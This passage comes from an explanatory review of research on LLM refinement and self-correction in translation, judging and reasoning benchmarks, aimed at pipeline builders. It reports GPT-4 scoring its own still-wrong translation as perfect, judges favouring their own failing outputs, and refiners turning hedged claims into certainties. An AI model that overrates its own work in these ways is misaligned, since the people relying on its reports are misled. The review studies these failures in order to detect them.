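Refining by segment takes a lot of compute. A 2,000-word document has roughly 40 to 100 segments, and the prompt for each one includes the whole source and translation. The model therefore processes 160,000 to 400,000 words of input in one pass.

### Weak and strong pairings

To find out how much the result depends on the draft, the researchers paired a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weak one, Qwen2.5-14B. Claude also scored these translations.

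| First translation by | Refined by | Before | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 65.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.8 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 85.7 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 89.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 raised Qwen's weak draft by 18 points in one refinement pass, but it scored 2.6 points higher, at 85.7, when it translated the text itself. Three refinement passes over the weak draft reached 88.3, while DeepSeek-V3's own translation followed by two refinements, also three passes, reached 89.7. Starting from the weak draft therefore saved DeepSeek-V3 no work and gave a slightly worse result.

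DeepSeek-V3 may have retranslated many of the sentences instead of repairing them. The experiment had no null draft to test this, but one comparison suggests that the weak draft helped. Working segment by segment, DeepSeek-V3 scored 83.1 when it refined Qwen's draft and 80.5 when it translated from scratch. A complete draft, even a poor one, might help a model keep names and tone consistent, but the difference could also come from the prompt.

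The weak refiner lowered the strong translation's score by about ten points. The result was still far better than anything Qwen2.5-14B produced from its own drafts. Anchoring, which lowered scores when refiners read wrong reasoning, preserved some of the translation's quality here.

### Do refiners look for errors?

A human editor correcting a translation usually changes only the faulty passages. Tan and colleagues tested whether refiners work similarly by checking whether the refiners change the words the model was least sure of when it wrote them.

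The test compares a random word that the refiner changed with a random word that it kept, and measures how often the model had given the changed word the lower probability. If refiners targeted words the model was unsure of, the figure would be well above 0.5. For DeepSeek-V3 it averaged 0.503 and was between 0.485 and 0.518 in every language pair. The refiner changed about a fifth of the words, and the model's confidence did not predict which ones.

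This is good evidence that uncertainty doesn't guide the edits, but weaker evidence that the edits don't target errors. A model can assign similar probabilities to two good synonyms and a high probability to a mistranslation. Comparing the edits with the errors the professionals marked would test this more directly.

When asked to list the errors in its own translations before refining them, DeepSeek-V3 gave a long and doubtful list of 1,921, while Claude found 643. Only about 12% of the errors Claude found matched one on DeepSeek-V3's list with the same category and severity and an overlapping location. Claude can be wrong too, but a refiner that works from such a list will change a lot of correct text.

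Tan and colleagues suggest that a refiner moves the text towards the kind of writing it tends to produce, and that the draft limits how far it can move. They call this "distribution projection". When they sampled 16 first translations of each document and refined them all, the overall scores became more alike, as we would expect if the refiner moves every draft towards the same style.

They also measured how probable the text was under DeepSeek-V3's own predictions. For a source $x$ and a translation $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the two measures are

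$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y) \qquad s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

The score $s(y)$ measures how probable the translation is as ordinary text, and $s(y \mid x)$ measures how probable it is as a translation of the source. After four rounds of refining by segment, $s(y)$ had risen by 0.057 and $s(y \mid x)$ had fallen by 0.175. The typical token had become about 6% more probable as ordinary text and 16% less probable as a translation of that source.

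The rise fits their view. The fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote its first translation at temperature 0, choosing the most likely token at each step given the source. Almost any rewrite, including a correct repair, would score lower on that measure.

### Prompts that raise or lower accuracy

GPT-OSS-120B is the main exception to the pattern of polish without correction. Its accuracy rose by 3.0 points in the professionals' scores, and by 4.4 when it listed the errors before revising. It also had the most to correct, since its accuracy score started at 58.8, while the other three models started between 72.9 and 77.5.

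Listing errors first gave all four models better accuracy than the general prompt, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but three still scored slightly below their first translations. So the lists may help a little, despite being unreliable.

A prompt that targets accuracy directly does more. It told the model to find mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated terms, and to keep everything else unchanged. The table shows how the accuracy score changed after four rounds, according to Claude:

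| Model | General prompt | Accuracy prompt | Rewriting without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.4 | +0.7 | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +2.8 | +3.4 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.6 | +1.6 | −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | +2.1 | −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1 | +1.4 | −12.4 |

All six models scored higher on accuracy with the accuracy prompt than with the general one, so refiners can correct meaning when the prompt restricts them to it. The gains are modest, and five of the six models scored lower overall with the accuracy prompt because they polished less. Professional translators didn't score this strategy.

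For both Qwen2.5 models, the prompt that asked only for fluency raised accuracy more than the accuracy prompt did (3.8 and 3.5 points). Some of these prompts' benefit may come from telling a weak refiner to leave most of the text alone.

The last column shows the results of polishing without the source. The prompt asked the refiner for the same meaning in better words. Fluency rose and accuracy fell for all six models.

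Paraphrasing a text can change what it claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences, and a judge model compared how certain each original and its paraphrase sounded. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases of scientific findings changed the certainty. Across the rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. For example, Qwen3-8B paraphrased a radiology report that gave lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and presented the disease as the explanation.

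Repeated rewriting makes more sentences in medical text sound more certain than the originals. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this to 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Changing the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Refiners risk the same problem because polishing often cuts hedges. An editor without access to the evidence has no reason to keep "may be due to" when "is due to" is shorter and stronger.

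### Factual slips and reasoning errors

Some content errors may be easier to refine away than others. Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, built a pipeline that decides whether a statement follows from a short clinical text:

1. A planner identifies the kind of reasoning that the question needs.
2. A solver answers with instructions written for that kind.
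3. A verifier looks for unsupported facts and faulty reasoning.
4. A refiner makes the smallest edits that fix what the verifier found.

They report that factual slips were easier to fix than reasoning errors. Some of their questions require weighing evidence, as when a doctor diagnoses a heart attack that nothing in the record supports. A refiner can correct an answer to such a question by removing an unsupported claim. Other questions require combining several conditions, such as a drug, its dose, its schedule and the patient's age. If the solver combined them wrongly, a small edit won't fix the answer. When GPT-4o-mini's refiner changed an answer, the change improved it 54% of the time on evidence questions and 23% on combination questions.

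The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The test had only 20 questions of each kind, with four runs per question. The paper claims that refinement corrected up to 39% of errors on evidence questions, but 39.3% is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini's refiner changed, for better or worse. In another table, accuracy on those questions is 64.0% both before and after refinement. The "before" figures in that table match the verifier's accuracy scores elsewhere in the paper, so one set may be mislabelled. Builders would need to test whether the difference between facts and reasoning holds.

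### How polish can pass for correction

Builders often have a language model judge long texts because experts are slow and expensive. Relying on a model's judgment can make it harder to tell polish from correction, especially when the model judges its own revisions.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 changed the wording of its translation without correcting the main error. The Yoruba source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats developing diabetes. A human annotator and GPT-4 both scored it −11 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. After two revisions, the translation began with "Presently" and ended with "he elaborated", but it still described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, while GPT-4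 now scored its translation 0.

The loop kept a revision only if the model's own score for it went up. Over many rounds, this selects for whatever the model rates highly. If the model overlooks a meaning error, nothing in the loop will remove it. After ten rounds on a sample of Yoruba translations, GPT-4 overrated its work by 14.6 points relative to human scores, up from 8.1 at the start. An automatic measure of fluency also rose, while the human scores showed no measurable improvement.

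In another test, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations from a separate system without trying to improve them. Translation quality fell, but the models treated their paraphrases as improvements.

Newer judges have a similar weakness. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge outputs against yes-or-no criteria. When the criteria were unit tests for programs, eight of the twelve were significantly more likely to pass their own failing outputs than an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but it was the most accurate judge, so this ratio compares two low error rates. On medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges, while four other models judged their own answers more harshly than others'.

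Two of their findings are useful for judging refined text. The preference was much stronger when a judge compared two texts side by side than when it checked one text against criteria. It was also stronger for communication criteria than for accuracy criteria.

Not all of this is favoritism. A model that got a hard question wrong may be unable to recognize any wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own bad answer with another model's equally bad one. On everyday requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. When they repeated earlier experiments, only about half of the self-preference findings remained statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues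 say that the preference they found persists after controlling for difficulty, so some of it is probably real.

Both causes lead the judge to miss errors in the refined text. Using a judge from a different model family deals with favoritism, but checking facts that are hard for every model requires a source or an expert.

Polished writing can mislead human readers too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how language models performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners found the style and language exceptionally good, but none of the models wrote a judgment that was consistent, logical and based on the right provisions. The examiners noticed this because they graded style and legal content separately. The paper warns that such texts can give non-experts a "false sense of legal correctness".

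### Checking facts and wording separately

Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a good model for a test in *CLFEC*. They took clean Chinese paragraphs on current affairs, finance, law and medicine, then added only language errors to some, only a factual error to others, and both to a third group, leaving the rest unchanged. With only a prompt, GLM-4.7 corrected 65.6% of the language errors and 38.1% of the factual ones, while Kimi-K2.5 corrected 67.4% and 30.8%. A single overall score would not have shown this gap. Both models also made many unnecessary edits. In the paragraphs with only a factual error, over three-quarters of their edits didn't match the answer key.

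With web search, GLM-4.7 corrected 77.7% of the factual errors and Kimi-K2.5 corrected 68.5%. Search worked better when the model fixed language and facts in the same pass than when it cleaned up the language first. It therefore makes sense to score facts and wording separately, even if one refiner corrects both.

The insurer from the earlier example could adapt this for letters to customers. Suppose a policy says burst-pipe damage *may* be covered if the customer reports it within 30 days. The draft says "Burst pipe damage may be covered, if reported in 60 days by customer", and the refiner changes this to "We cover damage from burst pipes as long as you tell us within 60 days".

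| Item | Draft | Refined letter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is a burst pipe | Right | Right | Stays right |
| Cover is possible, not certain | Right | Wrong | Broken |
| The deadline is 30 days | Wrong | Wrong | Stays wrong |
| Wording | Awkward | Clear | Improved |

The refined letter is easier to read, and it now promises money that the policy doesn't. To find out how often this happens, the insurer could do the following:

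1. Collect about a hundred drafts with their policy texts. Before anyone reads the refined letters, have an expert list the facts that each letter must get right, including amounts, dates, exceptions and hedges.
2. Copy some correct letters and insert one factual error and a few language errors into each. Leave others clean to count unnecessary changes.
3. Refine all of them with the real prompt, and save a direct answer for each question too.
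4. Have someone with the policy text mark every fact in the draft, the refined letter and the direct answer as right, wrong or missing. Mark added claims that the policy doesn't support as well. Hide which version is which.
5. Fill in the four cells for the facts, counting missing ones as wrong. Report unsupported additions separately.
6. Have different people score the wording, without the policy text and without the fact scores.
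7. If a language model does any of this, choose one from a different family than the refiner. Ask it about one text and one fact at a time, and have an expert recheck a sample.
8. Test that judge with letters that a model has paraphrased without correcting anything. If their fact scores go up, the judge is rewarding polish.

Facts in the same letter tend to be right or wrong together, so any significance test should compare whole letters. A sensible acceptance rule, set in advance, is that the refined letters must contain fewer factual errors than both the drafts and the direct answers, regardless of their wording scores. If the refined letters only read better, the insurer can still use the refiner for copy editing, with the policy text in its prompt and an instruction to leave every figure, condition and hedge unchanged.

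## Whether a model can correct its own output without outside help

When a model revises its own output, the pipeline no longer has a refiner with more knowledge than the drafter, which is its most obvious source of improvement. The builder can still supply new information, such as a test result or the policy text. Revision without new information is called *intrinsic self-correction*, and it requires the model to detect a mistake that it failed to avoid the first time.

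A model can in principle correct its own output, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only a moment to check 89 × 97. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often self-correction works in practice.

### The dispute of 2023

In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model does every job, with no extra training:

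1. It answers the question.
2. It reads its answer and writes feedback on it.
3. It rewrites the answer using that feedback.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for several rounds.

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints some of the results. In sentiment reversal, the model rewrites a text so that it expresses the opposite feeling.

| Model | Sentiment reversal, first answer | Sentiment reversal, refined | Maths, first answer | Maths, refined |
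|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.8 | 30.4 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| ChatGPT | 11.4 | 43.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The sentiment scores depend on which text a judge preferred, so they can rise because a revision is more polished as well as because it corrects errors. The maths scores, which depend on whether the answer is right, hardly changed. The paper that popularised self-correction therefore contained almost no evidence that the method corrects reasoning.

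Huang and colleagues tested reasoning directly later that year. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. Accuracy fell. GPT-4, for example, went from 191 right answers to 183. Accuracy rose only when the researchers used the known answers to decide which of the model's answers it should revise.

Revising only the wrong answers makes almost any revision method look good. On four-option questions, replacing each wrong answer with a random other option would fix a third of the errors. *Self-Refine* reports results under this rule in an appendix, and the gains in maths were still only 4.8% for GPT-3 and 0.7% for GPT-4.

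Huang and colleagues also objected to weak first prompts. Suppose the insurer's first prompt asks for a letter about a claim, and its feedback prompt asks whether the letter mentions the deadline and the right to appeal. The revised letter will probably mention both, and the first one may not. The improvement comes from the fuller instructions, not from the model finding a mistake. The model might have written the better letter straight away if the first prompt had included those instructions.

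*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research and turned such objections into conditions for a fair test. The revision shouldn't use information that a real user wouldn't have, and it should start from the best first answer the model can give. The survey found no earlier study in which feedback from a prompted model had led to successful self-correction on general tasks, except for tasks unusually suited to it, such as those with answers that split into parts the model can check one at a time.

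A third condition, just as important to someone building a pipeline, is that revision must beat other uses of the same computation, such as a longer first answer or a majority vote among several answers. Few of the newer studies test this.

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion with a benchmark called CorrectBench. They compared 11 correction methods on seven datasets, using about 100 questions from each. Four of the methods rely on the model alone. In RCI, the model criticizes its answer and improves it. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions that would test the answer and then answers them. The other two are Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion without tools, in which the model writes itself notes on what went wrong before trying again. These are average scores across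 several models:

| Method | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 18.6 | 86.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 |
| One call, reasoning step by step | 16.5 | 92.0 | 60.2 | 72.6 |
| RCI | 20.0 | 87.0 | 67.1 | 74.9 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.4 | 92.2 | 71.1 | 79.3 |
| Self-Refine | 40.7 | 91.7 | 69.5 | 81.8 |
| Reflexion without tools | 19.3 | 67.6 | 48.3 | 65.0 |

The largest gain, 22 points on GPQA, started from a first score of 18.6%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o's first score was 22.5%, even though the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3% on the Diamond questions in Ning and colleagues' experiment. Probably the first prompt was poor or the scoring program failed to parse many of the answers. Either way, much of the gain may come from repairing a bad first call, consistent with the objection about weak prompts.

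The results in the other columns are more believable. One call with step-by-step reasoning did as well as the best revisions on GSM8K, but not on MATH or AQUA, a set of algebra word problems. On those two, Self-Refine gained 7 to 8 points. Chain-of-Verification used about two and a half times as many tokens as a plain answer on MATH. Tie and colleagues compared the methods only with single calls, so a vote over two or three answers might have done as well as revision.

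They also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed and broke answers with Chain-of-Verification. On AQUA, it fixed 36.0% of wrong answers and broke 8.0% of right ones. They take this as a sign of effective correction, but 81.3% of Claude's first answers on AQUA were already right. At that baseline, the expected gain is

$$0.187 \times 0.360 - 0.813 \times 0.080 \approx 0.002$$

or about a fifth of a percentage point. The same calculation gives a similar gain on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. On GPQA it gives almost 19 points, but only because the first score there was 32.3%. The answers that Claude revised also seem to have come from several models, and its rate for its own mistakes could be lower.

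Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction adds little to reasoning models, which already check their work while they reason. Their evidence is mostly DeepSeek-V3, whose scores changed little. QwQ-32B, which they also class as a reasoning model, improved considerably on most datasets. But its initial score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, was only 19.9%, so revision may have been completing answers that the first call left unfinished.

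*RefineBench* (2025) is a stricter test, with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every item. The researchers let 34 models revise their answers up to four times. In one version, the model received no feedback and decided when to stop. In the other, it was told which items it had failed.

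| Model | First answer | After unguided revision | After revision with failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Unguided revision changed no model's score by more than 2.6 points, though there was plenty of room for improvement. Strong models could nearly always satisfy a requirement once told they had missed it. When the researchers listed only half of the missed requirements, the models fixed those and left most of the others uncorrected.

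In a third version, two models received the full checklist without being told which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. The researchers conclude that models can fix problems but struggle to identify them. That is probably right, but the experiment exaggerates the effect. Most checklists came from reference answers, so some items may give away part of the solution. The researchers also didn't supply the checklist with the first question, and a model that had it from the start might have needed no revision.

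The strict pass mark may also hide small improvements, since an answer that goes from six satisfied items to eight still fails. On law questions, however, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 without any feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its own answers on the 2024 AIME, although it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

Revision can fail when a model reasons less after its first answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn, and its later reasoning was mostly about whether the existing answer was consistent and well presented. In one example, it concluded that "no substantive refinements are needed". A builder who uses a reasoning model this way should check that the model reasons as much in the second pass as in the first.

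### When the model can check its answer

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks on which it does work. They chose some tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the best example is SAT. A SAT problem gives a logical formula, and the model has to make each variable true or false so that the whole formula is true. Take this one:

$$(A \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor C) \land (\lnot B \lor \lnot C)$$

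The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". If a model sets all three variables to true, it can check each bracket and find that the last one fails. Changing $B$ to false fixes it. Checking a solution to a long formula is tedious but straightforward, even though finding one can be very hard.

The researchers tested five models at temperature 0. Each model answered, then revisited its answer without feedback. On the harder question sets, it wrote a critique between these two steps. The researchers report fixed and broken answers as shares of all questions, which the table converts into correction rates ($c$) and corruption rates ($\gamma$). The BBEH figures are for open-ended questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the HLE figures are for multiple-choice questions.

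| Model | SAT, $c$ | SAT, $\gamma$ | BBEH, $c$ | BBEH, $\gamma$ | HLE, $c$ | HLE, $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 15% | 24% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 14% | 24% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 22% | 7% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT and BBEH, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% | 16% | 27% |

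On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their errors and changed almost none of their correct answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. The low rate of new errors suggests that the models were checking their answers. If Mistral had solved every formula again, it would probably have lost more of its correct answers, though it may have kept some because those formulas were easy.

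Accuracy also rose on HLE, by 1 to 7 points, but for a different reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 2.5 points, because only 11% of its first answers were right. Its second answer was right 23% of the time after a right first answer and 12% after a wrong one, which looks more like a second attempt at the question than a correction. Stav and colleagues correctly note that revision made at most 13.25% of all answers outside SAT go from right to wrong, but that figure doesn't show how few answers were right to begin with.

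GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also rated how checkable each BBEH task is and how much reasoning it needs. Average gains from revision tended to be larger on tasks rated higher for checkability (rank correlation 0.65) and reasoning (0.54). Revision helped little or not at all on tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film. The correlations support the idea that checkable answers help, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the larger gains.

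The study's word games suggest that asking a model to reconsider can lower its score on tasks with no right answer. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A model that changes nearly every answer isn't selecting which ones to fix, and a builder can detect this without an answer key by measuring how often the answers change.

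The study did not compare revision with putting the same effort into a new or longer first answer. On SAT, a model with room to check its assignment before answering might not need the second call.

### Models that leave right answers alone

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), focused on corruption. They had models revise their answers repeatedly on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps. Only three models avoided losing accuracy: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. All three broke fewer than 0.5% of their right answers. GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy. (The abstract gives the number of models as seven, although these groups add up to eight.)

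The losses seem to accumulate over several rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines the corruption rate separately for each round, and each round starts from the latest answer. GPT-4o-mini had a corruption rate of 2% and lost 6.2 points. One round at that rate can cost at most 2 points, and three rounds at most

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^3 = 5.9\%$$

so the loss took at least four rounds, if the rate is exact and both figures are for the same questions. A builder who runs only one round can therefore tolerate a somewhat higher rate than 0.5%.

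The limit also depends on the baseline, as the break-even condition implies, so builders should calculate their own.

Liu and Meng then gave GPT-4o-mini a "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising it. The corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and the loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. This is good evidence that corruption had caused the loss, but weaker evidence for self-correction, because if the model broke nothing and gained 0.2 points, it fixed only about two answers per thousand questions. Skipping the second pass would have worked almost as well and used less compute.

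A stopping rule based on the model's confidence also prevented harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered the score by 3.8 points. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent the damage and that gains require a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

### Finding, locating and repairing a mistake

A low correction rate can have several causes. The model may not realize that its answer is wrong. It may suspect an error but look for it in the wrong place, or it may find the faulty step but be unable to do that step correctly.

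Li measured these abilities separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, posted in January 2026. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems at temperature 0. Li then asked each model to judge whether its own wrong solutions were correct, and to fix them without help. In another condition, the model first identified the step it judged to be wrong and then received that answer as a hint.

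| Model | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many errors as it recognized. It probably solved many of the problems again and got a different answer, without deciding that the first was wrong. GPT-3.5 recognized most of its errors but fixed only about a quarter. So a model's ability to say whether its answer is right is a poor guide to its ability to improve that answer.

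Li tested recognition only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* also measured false alarms, in which a model calls a correct answer wrong. Models caught 55% of wrong first answers when they reviewed them in the style of Self-Refine, and 59% when they wrote verification questions first, with no increase in false alarms.

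Li's main claim is that weaker models fix a larger share of their mistakes, because the mistakes a strong model still makes are harder. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 corrected a weaker model's errors much more often than its own, but these data support it only weakly. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed 5. With three more fixes it would have matched GPT-3.5's rate, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The gap between them is clear only in the results after three rounds.

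Li's supporting breakdown of errors into calculation slips and deeper errors is doubtful because each model classified its own errors, including the one that recognized only 10% of them. Some of DeepSeek's 30 errors may also come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, which revision could not fix. A fairer test would compare the models on problems that all of them got wrong. All three models are also old, and a leading 2026 model would make too few errors on these problems to study.

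Even if Li is right, fixing a larger share of its errors doesn't by itself make a weaker model a better candidate for self-correction. Revision can also turn right answers wrong, and Li didn't measure how often that happened. DeepSeek had 470 right answers, so getting just over 1% of them wrong on revision would cancel its five fixes, while GPT-3.5 could lose 13% of its right answers before its gain disappeared.

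*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) claims that hints hurt every model, but they raised DeepSeek's fixes from 5 to 8. The paper cites earlier work in which models could repair an error once they knew where it was but couldn't find it themselves. The hints probably hurt the other two models because models wrote them, and a hint that pointed to the wrong step may have been worse than none.

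Small models have difficulty explaining their errors even when given the correct answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, then had them write a hint for their next attempt without revealing the answer. When the models retried the questions with their hints, average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them were rambling or repetitive.

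That gain is probably overstated. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so their scores couldn't fall, and there was no retry without a hint for comparison. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when it can see the answer will also fail when it can't. This doesn't quite follow, since a model can be bad at writing hints and still solve the problem on a second try. But it does suggest that small models' written criticism isn't very useful.

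### When the text seems to be someone else's

*Self-Correction Bench* found that adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced models' blind spot for their own errors by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct these errors, but didn't do so by default.

Chat software marks each piece of text in a prompt with a role, such as the user's message, the model's own output, or a result from a tool. Chen and colleagues tested whether this role matters when the words stay the same:

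1. They took a model's correct working on a problem and inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as one of the model's own thoughts.
2. They kept 30 problems on which the model carried on without correcting the claim.
3. They asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result.
4. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's memory.

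A judge model then decided whether the response had explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows how often it had, for some of the maths tests:

| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated as a user's message | Repeated as a memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
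| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% | 90% |

At least one outside role significantly increased the correction rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The attention drawn by repeating the claim wasn't the main cause, since repeating it inside the model's own reasoning raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by only 7 points. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral tag raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, and the memory role raised it to 70%. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

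These large differences are in what the models wrote about the error. Their final answers barely changed, because they often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong one. With 30 problems per test, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy, but it doesn't support the paper's broader suggestion that changing the role would close most of the gap in self-correction. The result is still useful to a builder who wants a record of the errors the second pass finds.

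Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from the memory entry in 3.3% of cases by default, but in 70% when instructed in one sentence to treat the memory as true and not verify it. This is another reason not to introduce a draft as the work of an expert.

Two other studies found little effect from authorship. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told models that an answer was either their own or another model's. The "own" label raised ratings by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. All 34 model versions in that comparison corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the answers were evidently too easy to correct for the test to reveal whether the label affects correction.

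In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used drafts that the models had actually written. Each draft broke an instruction that a program could check, such as writing in capitals, and the researchers offered an edit that the program had confirmed as a fix. Models rejected the fix 15.3% of the time when the draft was their own and 20.4% of the time when another model had written it. The difference is not significant, and with 85 drafts the study could have missed effects of up to about 13 points. The four models were all mid-sized, and the instructions left little room for taste.

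Models seem to accept valid corrections to their own work. This fits RefineBench, where strong models fixed almost everything pointed out in the feedback. They mainly have trouble finding the errors. Pasting the draft into a new conversation as text to review takes little effort and may help with that, but a builder should log which answers this fixes and which it breaks to check whether it helps.

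### Bias and toxicity

Self-correction often looks more successful when the aim is to remove bias or offensive language. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues study instructions that give only a general goal, such as avoiding stereotypes, without saying what might be wrong with the response, so the model has to rely on its existing knowledge. They report that performance converges, which suggests that further rounds won't bring steady gains.

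A better score on such a task doesn't show that the model recognized a problem, because the instruction specifies which kind of language to prefer, and the model can move any text in that direction, even text that had nothing wrong with it. Suppose a draft reference says that an engineer is "surprisingly technical for a woman". The refiner might change this to "has impressive technical skills for her background". The new version sounds more acceptable but still implies a low expectation, and a program that looks for offensive words would pass both versions.

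The objection about weak first prompts also applies here. If "avoid stereotypes" appears only in the revision prompt, the comparison measures the effect of that instruction, which might have worked as well in the first prompt. A fair test would include the instruction in both prompts. It would also mix biased drafts with harmless ones, ask the model to name the problem before rewriting, and have people score meaning separately from tone. If the model rewrites the harmless drafts as heavily as the biased ones, it is adjusting the tone of every draft.

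## What makes correction work: outside evidence and training

As the RefineBench results showed, strong models can usually fix a mistake once someone points it out. Feedback like this shows the refiner what to change and which answers to leave alone.

### A reliable test and a test with gaps

Suppose a pipeline tests every answer and sends only the rejected ones to the refiner. The test rejects a share $d$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones. If the refiner fixes a share $k$ of the wrong answers it receives and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, then

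$$c = d\,k \qquad \gamma = f\,b$$

A test that never rejects a right answer has $f = 0$, so the corruption rate is zero however careless the refiner is.

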